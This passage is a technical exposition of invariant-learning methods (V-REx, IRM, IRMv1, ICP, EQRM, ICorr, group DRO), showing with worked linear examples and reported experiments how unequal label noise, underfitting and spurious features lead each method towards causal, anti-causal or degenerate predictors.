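The rows in which two or three variances change also need a qualification. With only two domains, one variance can rise while another falls, and the changes can cancel. Suppose $\sigma_1^2 = 1$ in both domains, $\sigma_Y^2$ rises from 1 to 2 and $\sigma_2^2$ falls from 2 to 1. Then $b_1 = b_2 = 0.5$ has a risk of 0.75 in both domains, although according to the table no equal-risk predictor exists.

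The same cancellation can prevent V-REx from finding the causal predictor even when the label noise is constant. If $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ in both domains while $\sigma_1^2$ rises from 1 to 2 and $\sigma_2^2$ falls from 2 to 1, the causal predictor has risk 1 in both. But $b_1 = 0.5$ and $b_2 = 0.25$ give risk 0.75 in both, and therefore a lower V-REx objective. Adding domains whose variances don't all change together rules out such cancellations.

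### A numerical example

Now let $N_1$ and $N_2$ have variance 1 in both domains, and let the variance of $N_Y$ be 0.5 in domain A and 2 in domain B. With equal amounts of data from each, the predictors compare as follows:

| Predictor | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Risk in A | Risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 12$ | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 100$ | 0.211 | 0.789 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
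| V-REx, $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 0.110 | 0.890 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| V-REx, unlimited $\beta$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causal predictor | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |

The lowest achievable risks are about 0.33 in A and 0.67 in B, so most of the gap between ERM's risks comes from noise. ERM's excess risk is 0.07 in A and 0.04 in B, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for V-REx with an unlimited penalty.

A moderate penalty helps the noisier domain, B. ERM's coefficients are a compromise between the two domains, and the risk in B would be lower with a larger $b_2$ because its labels are noisier. As $\beta$ rises to 12, the model becomes less accurate in A and its excess risk in B falls to zero. At $\beta = 12$, the predictor is the same one that worst-case training would produce. Any stronger penalty raises the risk in both domains.

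V-REx approaches the anti-causal predictor slowly as $\beta$ grows. The gap between the risks is $1.5(1 - b_2)^2$, and the penalty depends on its square, so the penalty's gradient shrinks quickly as $b_2$ nears 1. When the penalty is strong, halving the distance between $b_2$ and 1 takes a $\beta$ about eight times as large. A moderate $\beta$ therefore produces a model that relies on both inputs, with more weight on the effect than under ERM.

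The training risks alone don't show which noise term differs between domains. In a second pair of domains, let $N_Y$ have a variance of 1.25 in both, and let the variance of $N_2$ be 0.52 in A and 1.48 in B. ERM then chooses exactly the same coefficients as before, and its risks are again 0.41 and 0.70. But the gap now comes from $N_2$ and is $0.96\,b_2^2$, so a strong penalty pushes $b_2$ towards 0 instead of 1. V-REx would end up with the causal predictor, which has a risk of 1.25 in both domains.

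V-REx treats the two pairs differently because it also responds to how the risks change with the coefficients. It moves towards whichever predictor makes the gap between the risks smaller, without identifying the kind of noise. Someone with the data could tell the pairs apart by fitting a model to $X_1$ alone, since its error variance would be 0.5 and 2 in the two domains of the first pair and 1.25 in both domains of the second. But they could interpret these variances as label noise only if they already knew that $X_1$ is the cause.

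### Experiments with unequal noise

Krueger and colleagues tested REx on eight linear tasks designed by IRM's developers, in which the inputs included several causes and effects of the label. The noise in the effects varied between domains in four tasks, and the noise in the label varied in the other four. Within each group, two tasks had a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the label, and two mixed causes and effects, so that a single input could contain some of each.

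The experiments use the settings of the original IRM experiments, but with only seven trials per task. The table gives the mean squared error between the estimated and true coefficients, so lower is better. A variable that is an effect of the target has a true coefficient of zero.

| Noise that varies | Hidden confounder | Inputs | IRM, causes | REx, causes | IRM, effects | REx, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
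| Effects | No | Separate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Effects | No | Mixed | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Effects | Yes | Separate | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Effects | Yes | Mixed | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | No | Separate | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 19.152 |
| Label | No | Mixed | 0.039 | 7.765 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for mixed inputs probably result from how the error is split, since none of those inputs is purely an effect. Krueger and colleagues report that REx also performed poorly on the two tasks that combined unequal label noise with a hidden confounder.

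When only the noise in the effects varied, REx and IRM both recovered the true coefficients almost exactly. When the label noise varied and the inputs were separate, REx's error on the effects was 19.15, compared with 0.10 for IRM. REx's error corresponds to coefficients of around 4.4 that should have been zero. IRM's errors also rose but stayed small. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting the variance of each domain's labels from its risk, but this didn't solve the problem.

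These results support the algebra's conclusion that unequal label noise makes REx fail, but they don't show that REx learned the anti-causal predictor. In the two-input example, equalizing the risks pushes the coefficient of the cause to zero. In the task with separate inputs, however, REx's error on the causes was only 0.04, so the model was still using the causes unless their true coefficients were small.

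IRM can do better because it doesn't compare the amount of error across domains. Krueger and colleagues explain that REx assumes the whole distribution of the label given its causes is the same in every domain, while IRM assumes only that the label's average given its causes is the same. In the linear example, the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in every domain, even when the variance of $N_Y$ changes.

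### Other methods that assume equal noise

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, predates REx and IRM. It looks for the causes of a label by fitting a linear model and testing whether its errors have the same distribution in every domain. The reasoning is that if a model uses the true causes, its errors are the label's own noise. Interventions on the inputs don't change that noise, so the distribution of errors should be the same across domains.

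ICP's test is stricter than REx's. If the label noise were normal in one domain and took only two values in another, with the same variance in both, the causal predictor would have equal risks but fail ICP's test. A change in the noise variance makes both methods fail, because it changes the average squared error as well as the distribution of the errors.

In the numerical example where the label noise varies, a single linear model fitted to the pooled data has these error variances:

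| Inputs used | Error variance in A | Error variance in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| $X_1$ | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| $X_2$ | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.70 |

With enough data, ICP's test would reject all four sets of inputs, including the true cause, so ICP would give no answer. That is safer than returning a wrong predictor, as V-REx would, since it always returns one. In a small sample, however, $X_2$ alone would be the hardest set to reject, because its two variances are the closest. ICP could then identify the effect as a cause.

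Eastwood and colleagues developed a newer method, empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM), which also depends on noise being equal across domains when it is used to find causes. They treat domains as random draws from a larger population, so a model's risk in a new domain is random. EQRM minimises a chosen quantile of this risk, the level that the risk stays below in a fraction $\alpha$ of domains, instead of the average or the worst risk. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives the median, and values close to 1 give nearly the worst case.

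EQRM has to estimate this quantile from the training domains. If it assumes that the risks follow a normal distribution, it minimises

$$\hat\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training risks, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 2.33 for $\alpha = 0.99$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this multiplier grows without limit and forces the risks to be equal, just as a large $\beta$ does in V-REx. In the numerical example, $\alpha = 0.99$ gives $b_2 = 0.79$, about the same as V-REx with $\beta = 100$.

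Eastwood and colleagues prove a theorem about when equal risks lead to the causal predictor. It applies to a linear model with squared error. Let $d$ be the vector of differences between the true and estimated coefficients, $X$ the vector of inputs and $N$ the label noise. The risk in domain $e$ is then

$$R_e = d^\top \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,d + 2\,d^\top\mathbb{E}_e[NX] + \mathbb{E}_e[N^2].$$

The last term is the causal predictor's risk, because $d = 0$ removes the other two. The theorem assumes this term is the same in every domain. An equal-risk predictor can then match or beat the causal one only if the first two terms have the same sum in every domain and that sum is zero or negative. The theorem also assumes the domains are varied enough that only $d = 0$ satisfies this condition, in which case the causal predictor has the lowest risk of all equal-risk predictors.

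This requires much less varied data than the REx theorem for linear models, which needed three interventions on every input. It is enough to have a baseline domain without interventions and, for each input, one domain where an intervention fixes that input at a suitable value. Inputs that aren't effects of the label may need no intervention, as long as they are not too closely correlated with one another.

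The equal-noise assumption remains, however, and Eastwood and colleagues say that it is necessary for any method that infers causes from equal risks.

They also ran EQRM on simulated data from the linear example, with 1,000 domains and 200,000 samples in each. The variance of $N_Y$ was 2 in every domain, and only the variance of $N_2$ differed between domains. As $\alpha$ approached 1, the coefficients approached those of the causal predictor. This confirms the theorem in a case that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't test what happens when label noise varies.

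Krueger and colleagues argue that forbidding interventions on the label is not too restrictive. But the noise can change even when the label's equation stays the same. Suppose an unrecorded variable $U$ also causes the label, so that $Y = X_1 + U + E$ for some random error $E$. For a model given only $X_1$ and $X_2$, the label noise is $U + E$. If $U$ varies more among patients at one hospital than at another, the hospitals have unequal noise even though $Y$ depends on its causes in the same way at both.

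Uneven records, like those of the four cardiology hospitals in the first section, can have a similar effect, because a cause available as an input at one hospital can be part of the noise at another.

### When equal risk is the goal

Eastwood and colleagues argue that choosing the anti-causal predictor is sometimes reasonable. Someone who only wants reliable predictions may care more about keeping the risk stable than about finding what causes the label, and the causal predictor's risk isn't stable when the label noise can grow. Someone who does want to find the causes should prefer a method like IRM, which doesn't assume equal noise.

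In the linear example, the causal predictor's risk is $\sigma_Y^2$, while the anti-causal predictor's is $\sigma_2^2$. If the label noise grows without limit, so does the causal predictor's risk, but the anti-causal predictor's stays at 1. If the noise in $X_2$ grows instead, the positions are reversed. The table gives the risks in two possible new domains, using the coefficients from the numerical example:

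| Predictor | $\sigma_Y^2 = 10$, $\sigma_2^2 = 1$ | $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$, $\sigma_2^2 = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10 | 1 |
| Anti-causal | 1 | 10 |
| ERM | 2.28 | 3.28 |

The argument therefore relies on REx's assumption that new domains will differ in the same ways as the training domains. If only the label noise varied in training, nothing in the data indicates that $N_2$ might change. The anti-causal predictor also fails if $X_2$ depends differently on the label in a new domain. For example, if a new instrument gave $X_2 = 2Y + N_2$ instead of $Y + N_2$, the predictor's risk would rise from 1 to 3 when all three variances are 1. The causal predictor does not use $X_2$, so changes to $X_2$ cannot affect it.

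Even if only the label noise changes, it has to change a great deal before the anti-causal predictor, which has equal risk across domains, does better than ERM. With $\sigma_2^2 = 1$, ERM's risk is about $0.31 + 0.20\,\sigma_Y^2$, so the anti-causal predictor has lower risk only when $\sigma_Y^2$ is above 3.5. In the noisier training domain, $\sigma_Y^2$ was only 2. ERM has lower risk in both training domains, so it is the better choice for someone who expects new domains to resemble them.

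In case N, equal risks bring no such protection. The linear model can keep its risk stable because $X_2$ carries information about the label's noise, but in case N no input does. If B's targets became ±2 instead of ±0.9, the risk there would rise to 4 under both ERM and V-REx, and V-REx would still have a higher risk in A than ERM. Equal risk would benefit only someone who considers it a requirement of fairness, and that person would be accepting a risk of 0.81 in A, where 0.01 was possible, without lowering the risk in B.

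## How invariant risk minimisation treats noise and underfitting

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) checks whether the same predictor is the best one in every domain, given the features the model uses, rather than comparing the sizes of the risks. The best predictor in a noisy domain can still have a high risk there, so IRM tolerates some unequal noise that misleads V-REx. But a model that ignores useful information can also pass this check.

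### The two-level problem and the gradient penalty

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the inputs into features, and a final layer $w$ turns the features into a prediction. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every domain } e.$$

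The first part of the objective is the same as ERM with equal domain weights. The constraint requires that, with the features held fixed, no other final layer has a lower risk in any domain. Under squared error, the best final layer outputs the average label for each value of the features, so the constraint can be met if that average is the same in every domain where the value occurs.

This problem is hard to solve directly because each candidate representation needs a separate optimisation in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues considered penalising the distance between the shared final layer and each domain's best one, but this penalty fails in the linear example from the previous section. If the representation multiplies $X_2$ by a small number $c$, the best final layer compensates with a weight proportional to $1/c$. The distance grows as $c$ shrinks, then drops suddenly at $c = 0$,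 where the causal predictor lies.

Their practical version, IRMv1, uses a gradient instead. The representation now produces the whole prediction $f$, and the final layer is a single number $w$, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

If scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would lower the risk in some domain, the derivative there is not zero and the training objective adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$.

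### Why label noise can cancel

For squared error, the derivative is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_e\left[(f(X) - Y)\,f(X)\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_e\left[f(X)\left(f(X) - \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X]\right)\right].$$

The two forms are equal because $f(X)$ is constant once $X$ is known, so the label affects the derivative only through its average given $X$. The label's variance around that average adds to the risk but not to the derivative.

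In case N from the first section, the targets were ±0.1 in domain A and ±0.9 in domain B. If the model outputs $a$ in A and $b$ in B, the derivatives are $2a^2$ and $2b^2$. Outputting 0 makes both derivatives zero and minimises both risks, so IRMv1 gives the right answer for every $\lambda$. V-REx with $\beta = 10$ instead output about ±0.77 in A.

Arjovsky and colleagues allow for this kind of noise when they define the domains a model should handle. The label's average given its causes must stay the same across domains, but its variance can change within a finite range. They allow this because "varying noise levels appear in real problems" and don't change the best prediction rule.

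### The linear example under IRM

In the linear example, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The average of $Y$ given $X_1$ doesn't depend on how noisy $Y$ is, but its average given both inputs does, because $X_2$ contains the noise in $Y$. IRM therefore has to select which inputs to use.

For the predictor $f = b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$, let $s = b_1 + b_2$. The derivative is zero when

$$s(1-s)\,\sigma_1^2 + b_2(1-b_2)\,\sigma_Y^2 - b_2^2\,\sigma_2^2 = 0.$$

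In the numerical example, $\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_2^2 = 1$, while $\sigma_Y^2$ is 0.5 in domain A and 2 in domain B. Subtracting the condition for A from the one for B gives $1.5\,b_2(1-b_2) = 0$, so $b_2$ must be 0 or 1. If $b_2 = 1$, the condition becomes $s(1-s) = 1$, which has no real solution because $s(1-s)$ is at most 1/4. If $b_2 = 0$, then $b_1$ must be 0 or 1.

This leaves the causal predictor, $f = X_1$, and the zero predictor, $f = 0$. Their total risks are 2.5 and 4.5, so IRM chooses the causal predictor. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$, IRMv1 gives $X_2$ a coefficient of about 0.06, which falls to about 0.006 at $\lambda = 100$. V-REx instead moves towards the predictor that uses only $X_2$.

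IRM also reaches the causal predictor if only the variance of $N_2$ differs, because subtracting the conditions then leaves $b_2^2 = 0$. In the numerical example, the causal predictor has higher risks than ERM, at 0.5 and 2 compared with 0.41 and 0.70. In exchange, it protects against changes in $X_2$, though these may never happen.

IRM doesn't recover the causal predictor for every set of variances. Suppose $X_2$ measures the label more precisely, with $\sigma_2^2 = 0.1$ in both domains. If $b_2 = 1$, the condition is now $s(1-s) = 0.1$, which has real solutions. The better one has $b_1 \approx -0.11$ and a risk of about 0.11 in both domains, so IRM selects it over the causal predictor even though it relies almost entirely on the effect.

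If the variables are normally distributed, the average label given this predictor's output equals the output in both domains, so the predictor also satisfies IRM's original constraint. The problem therefore doesn't come from IRMv1's approximation. A third domain with a different $\sigma_2^2$ would rule out this predictor. It also can't arise in Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the example, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are both 10 in one domain and both 20 in the other, because the condition can then hold in both domains only if $b_2 = 0$.

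They also tested IRMv1 on the eight larger linear tasks that Krueger and colleagues later used for REx. In four of these, the variance of the label noise ranged from 0.04 to 25 across the three training domains. IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight tasks, usually by orders of magnitude.

### Noise from finite samples

Label noise cancels in the true derivative, but developers can only estimate the derivative from data. If $\hat g$ is an unbiased estimate of the true value $g$, then

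$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g),$$

so squaring the estimate makes the penalty too large on average. For the causal predictor in the numerical example, $g$ is zero, but with $n$ examples from each domain, the variance of $\hat g$ is $4\sigma_1^2\sigma_Y^2/n$. This is $2/n$ in A and $8/n$ in B, so the noisier domain adds more to the penalty. With 100 examples per domain and $\lambda = 100$, the causal predictor would pay an average penalty of 10 on top of its total risk of 2.5. The zero predictor pays no penalty, so its total of 4.5 would look better.

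Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by estimating the derivative on two separate random batches from the same domain and multiplying the results. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the product equals $g^2$ on average. This works when the batches are fresh samples from the domain. But training usually reuses a fixed dataset many times, and the product then estimates the squared derivative on that dataset, which still includes the dataset's sampling error.

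Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that even a small sampling error can make IRMv1 fail. They simplified Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour, and used three training domains. To imitate sampling error, they then made changes of at most half a percentage point to the rates at which each input disagreed with the label. Before the change, a predictor based on shape had zero penalty in every domain. Afterwards, only the zero predictor did. IRMv1's solution barely changed at small values of $\lambda$, but above a certain value it switched abruptly to the zero predictor.

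### Where flipped labels break the tolerance

Random label flips change the label's average as well as its variance. Suppose a feature $h$ and a label $Y$ each equal +1 or −1, and they differ only when the recorded label is wrong, which happens 25% of the time in one domain and 10% in the other. When $h = 1$, the average label is 0.5 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second.

A logistic model outputs the log-odds of the label, and under log loss the best values are

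$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10 \quad \text{and} \quad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20.$$

No single output is best in both domains, so $h$ fails IRM's constraint, even though the domains differ only in noise and the best yes-or-no prediction is $h$ in both.

If the model outputs $c\,h$, IRMv1's derivative in a domain with flip rate $\alpha$ is $c\,[\mathrm{sigmoid}(c) - (1-\alpha)]$, where the sigmoid converts log-odds into a probability. The derivative is zero in both domains only when $c = 0$. As $\lambda$ increases to about 18, the best model's confidence in the more likely label falls gradually from 82.5% to about 80%, then drops suddenly to about 52%. Its accuracy doesn't change, because its yes-or-no predictions stay the same.

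The problem affects all binary classification. A label of ±1 with average $m$ has variance $1 - m^2$, so the noise level can't change unless the average does. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) states more generally that, with log loss and an unrestricted final layer, IRM requires the whole distribution of the label given the representation to be the same in every domain. This is as strict as REx's assumption, so IRM's tolerance of unequal noise is mainly useful in regression.

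There is an exception when the inputs reveal the domain, because the model can then output 1.10 in one domain and 2.20 in the other. But it could also use a spurious feature differently in each training domain, and IRM's constraint would no longer exclude that feature.

### Noise in the inputs and invariant correlation

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, argue that both IRMv1 and V-REx fail in noisy domains. Their alternative, ICorr, penalises the variance across domains of

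$$\rho_e = \mathbb{E}_e\left[(f - \mathbb{E}_e[f])\,Y\right].$$

The paper calls $\rho_e$ a correlation, but it is a covariance because it is not divided by the standard deviations. The difference matters because noise in the inputs changes the correlation.

In their theory, the input noise differs between domains, while the label noise is the same everywhere. In the simplest version, the label is $Y = Z + N_Y$, but the model sees only $X = Z + \eta$, where the variance of the measurement error $\eta$ differs between domains. They prove that the predictor $f = X$, which would be the right one without measurement error, has the same covariance with the label in every domain, because $\eta$ is unrelated to $Y$. They also prove that IRMv1's derivative isn't always zero for this predictor.

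The second result is less of a criticism of IRMv1 than it appears. If $\eta$ has mean zero and variance $t^2$, the derivative for $f = X$ is $2t^2$. Measurement error flattens the relation between an input and the label (see the first section), so the best slope in a noisy domain is below 1, and IRMv1 correctly detects that scaling the predictions down would lower the risk. If $t^2$ differs between domains, no slope is best in all of them, and a strict form of IRM allows only the zero predictor. ICorr allows any slope, so the risk term determines the compromise between domains.

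The theorem about ICorr shows only that the desired predictor passes the test, so other predictors could pass too. It also assumes that the hidden feature $Z$ has the same distribution in every domain. The linear example shows what happens without that assumption. The covariance there is $s\,\sigma_1^2 + b_2\,\sigma_Y^2$, and with unlimited penalties and all other variances equal to 1, the methods give:

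| Noise whose variance differs between two domains | V-REx | IRM | ICorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N_Y$ | Anti-causal | Causal | Causal |
| $N_2$ | Causal | Causal | Same as ERM |
| $N_1$ | Same as ERM | Same as ERM | $-0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ |
| $N_1$ and $N_Y$, equal within each domain | Anti-causal | Causal | Zero predictor |

ICorr finds the causal predictor when only the label noise differs. When only $N_2$ differs, its penalty is zero for every predictor, so it has no effect. If the spread of the cause itself differs, ICorr penalises the causal predictor. In the original IRM example (last row), predictors can have equal covariances only if those covariances are zero. ICorr also fails with the flipped labels above, since the covariance of $c\,h$ with the label is proportional to $1 - 2\alpha$.

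Jin and colleagues first tested the methods in the two-input version of Colored MNIST, with different measurement errors in each training domain. With an unlimited penalty, IRMv1 and V-REx both gave the zero predictor, while ICorr used shape alone and matched the best invariant predictor. But IRMv1 gave the zero predictor only when $\lambda$ exceeded about 40 million, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary settings.

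They then trained neural networks on Colored MNIST, adding random noise to the images in one of the two training domains. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs on a test domain without added noise:

| Method | No training noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| V-REx | 69.0% | 43.2% | 33.0% |
| ICorr | 68.3% | 53.7% | 44.2% |

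ICorr was the most accurate method in both noisy settings, but guessing would score about 50%. Its best runs reached 69.4% and 68.1%, although they would be hard to identify without labels from the test domain. Jin and colleagues kept the settings that earlier researchers had used for the noise-free task, so IRMv1 and V-REx might do better after tuning. Every domain had 25% of its labels flipped, so the experiment doesn't test unequal label noise.

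### Underfitting that the penalty misses

The IRMv1 penalty doesn't measure how widely labels scatter around the prediction. Suppose the targets in some domain are 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the model outputs 2. The derivative in the penalty is $2 \times 2 \times \mathbb{E}[2 - Y] = 0$. If nothing in the inputs predicts which target will occur, 2 is the best output. If another input determines the target and the model ignores it, the whole risk of 1 comes from underfitting, but the penalty is still zero. The penalty therefore doesn't distinguish noise from underfitting, and only the risk term favours using the missing input, as in ERM.

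The zero predictor is the extreme case, since its derivative is zero for any labels. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't truly invariant when the label's average differs from zero, and rely on the risk term to rule it out, but the risk term doesn't always rule out the zero predictor. In case U, the targets were 0 in domain A and 1 in domain B. If the model can output only a constant $c$, the derivatives are $2c^2$ in A and $2c(c-1)$ in B, and both are zero only at $c = 0$.

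With equal domain weights, ERM and V-REx would both output 0.5 and have a risk of 0.25 in each domain. At $\lambda = 10$, IRMv1 outputs about 0.03, which raises the risk in B to 0.95. The original IRM problem has no solution here, because the best constant differs between the two domains. So when a model lacks the capacity to fit both domains, IRMv1 can make it fit one of them much worse.

If the model can use $x$, it can output $x$ and reduce both risks and both penalties to zero, but ERM finds this solution too. More generally, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove that under covariate shift ERM and IRM reach the same predictor with enough data, and that the bounds on how much data they need are similar. IRM doesn't give a neglected domain extra weight as V-REx does, which may help explain why V-REx did better on the unbalanced versions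 of Colored MNIST.

Ahuja and colleagues find that IRM has an advantage over ERM when a feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. In these cases, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can get close to the causal predictor. Their bound implies that halving the remaining distance to that predictor takes about 16 times as much data. They also compared the methods on the original Colored MNIST and three new variants. IRM did much better than ERM on the original and on the two variants with hidden causes, and about the same on the variant with covariate shift.

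They also prove that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk, but the proof assumes that label noise is equal in every domain. Without that assumption, one very noisy domain could determine the worst-case risk, and a different predictor might do better there.

### Spurious features that pass the test

IRMv1 can also keep a feature that the original IRM problem would remove. In Kamath and colleagues' main example, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

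For a predictor $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, where $X_1$ is shape and $X_2$ is colour, let $a = 0.8$ be the average of $X_1Y$ and $b_e$ the average of $X_2Y$ in domain $e$. IRMv1's derivative is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 - a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2\,(2a\,w_1 - 1) = 0.$$

This can hold for two values of $b_e$ only if the last term is zero, so either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$. The first option gives the invariant predictor, $0.8X_1$, and the zero predictor. The second gives $w_2 \approx \pm 0.33$, so a predictor can rely on colour without any penalty. The table shows half the mean squared error:

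| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. In the first training domain, when shape and colour both indicate +1, the model outputs 0.956, slightly above the average label of 0.946. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, it outputs 0.294, below the average label of 0.385. These errors cancel in the single average that IRMv1 checks, whereas IRM's original constraint requires the right output in each case.

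More training domains don't solve this, because the extra solution has zero penalty however reliably colour predicts the label. According to Kamath and colleagues, it remains the preferred solution as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in every training domain. The extra solution exists only when shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time. The usual version of Colored MNIST flips 25% of the labels, and in this simplified model that noise prevents this failure in IRMv1.

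The effect was weaker in practice. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1's test loss was about the same as ERM's rather than higher, though IRMv1 did lose the advantage it had on the usual version.

Even the original IRM problem can have several invariant predictors with different risks. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, two predictors each use a different input, and both satisfy the constraint in every domain. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where a higher $\theta$ means its input is uninformative more often. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects the second predictor, which does worse than the first in any new domain where $\theta$ is positive. Differences in the second predictor's risk between domains are a sign that its performance is unstable,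 but IRM does not take them into account.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM is more likely to fail as the number of unstable features grows. In the paper's model, the label determines the mean of every feature, and each feature is normally distributed around its mean. Some features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, but the $d_e$ unstable features, called environmental, do not. The best coefficient for a feature with mean $\pm\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is $2\mu/\sigma^2$. A combination of environmental features can therefore pass IRM's test if its ratio of mean to variance is the same in every training domain.

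This combination has $d_e$ weights, one per environmental feature, and must satisfy one equation per training domain. Such a combination therefore generally exists if there are no more domains than environmental features. Adding it to the stable features gives lower risk than using the stable features alone, so IRM includes it. With more domains than environmental features, a linear representation that passes the test uses only the stable features, apart from special cases. Most datasets have only a few domains, while images may have thousands of environmental features.

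For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero because it rarely behaves like ERM on training examples. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, their bound implies that it does so on at most about four training examples in a million. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it matches ERM on almost every example. If the environmental features' relation to the label also reverses strongly enough, it gets nearly all of those examples wrong.

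The theorem proves that this predictor exists, but training may not find it. Its existence means that a penalty close to zero is weak evidence that a flexible model will behave invariantly in new domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar methods.

### Attempts to repair the penalty

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, still uses the original gradient penalty and assumes that only the spurious relations vary between training domains. Other researchers have changed the penalty.

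Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that IRMv1's penalty is small whenever the training risk is small. If the total training risk is at most $\delta$, each domain's penalty, a squared derivative, is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the derivative can change. A network that has memorised every training label therefore incurs no penalty, whichever features it uses.

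One alternative to IRMv1 replaces the squared average derivative with the average of the squared derivatives for individual examples. It then combines these averages across domains using either REx's variance penalty or its extrapolated worst case. On simulated data, the worst-case version reduced the error in the causal coefficients by 29% to 72% compared with IRMv1. On four image datasets, the variance version raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while the worst-case version lowered it to 68.0%.

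However, squaring before averaging removes IRMv1's tolerance of noise. For squared error, the new quantity is $4\,\mathbb{E}_e[(f-Y)^2f^2]$, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. In the numerical example, the causal predictor had a derivative of zero in both domains. Its new penalty terms are 2 in A and 8 in B, while those of the zero predictor are still zero. The simulations used the same label noise in every domain, so they don't show how much this matters.

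*diffIRM* (2025), a method for forecasting across networks, generates extra domains and trains a separate predictor for each one. Its penalty is the shared model's loss minus the separate predictor's loss in the same domain, averaged over the domains. Noise that no model can predict adds equally to both losses, so it cancels in the expected difference, even for flipped labels. The penalty also detects underfitting caused by using one model for every domain, provided the separate predictors have enough data to fit well. It can't detect underfitting that the shared and separate predictors have in common.

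## Worst-case risk and excess risk

Worst-case training minimizes only the highest domain risk. If that risk is high because the labels are noisy, training concentrates on a domain it can't improve and may neglect domains it could improve. The usual remedy is to subtract a measure of each domain's difficulty from its risk before comparing domains. This can stop a noisy domain from dominating, but it doesn't stop a model from using spurious features.

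### How a noisy domain can hold the maximum

Group DRO minimises the largest of the domains' risks, or equivalently their largest weighted average:

$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f) = \min_f \max_{\substack{q_e \geq 0 \\ \sum_e q_e = 1}} \sum_e q_e R_e(f).$$

*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the second form to treat training as a game. One player adjusts the model to lower the weighted risk, while the other moves weight towards the domains where the model does badly. These weights are never negative, so raising a domain's risk never lowers the group DRO objective, though it can lower the V-REx objective.

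Group DRO works well when a domain's risk is high because ERM gives that domain too little weight. In case U from the first section, ERM's constant output had a risk of 0.81 in the smaller domain. Group DRO lowers the worst risk to 0.25, regardless of each domain's share of the data.

In case N, the noise keeps the risk in B at 0.81 or more whatever the model outputs. Group DRO therefore outputs 0 in B, but in A, where the targets are ±0.1, any output between about −0.89 and 0.89 leaves the maximum risk unchanged. Within that range, group DRO doesn't push the output towards or away from 0, whereas V-REx pushes it away.

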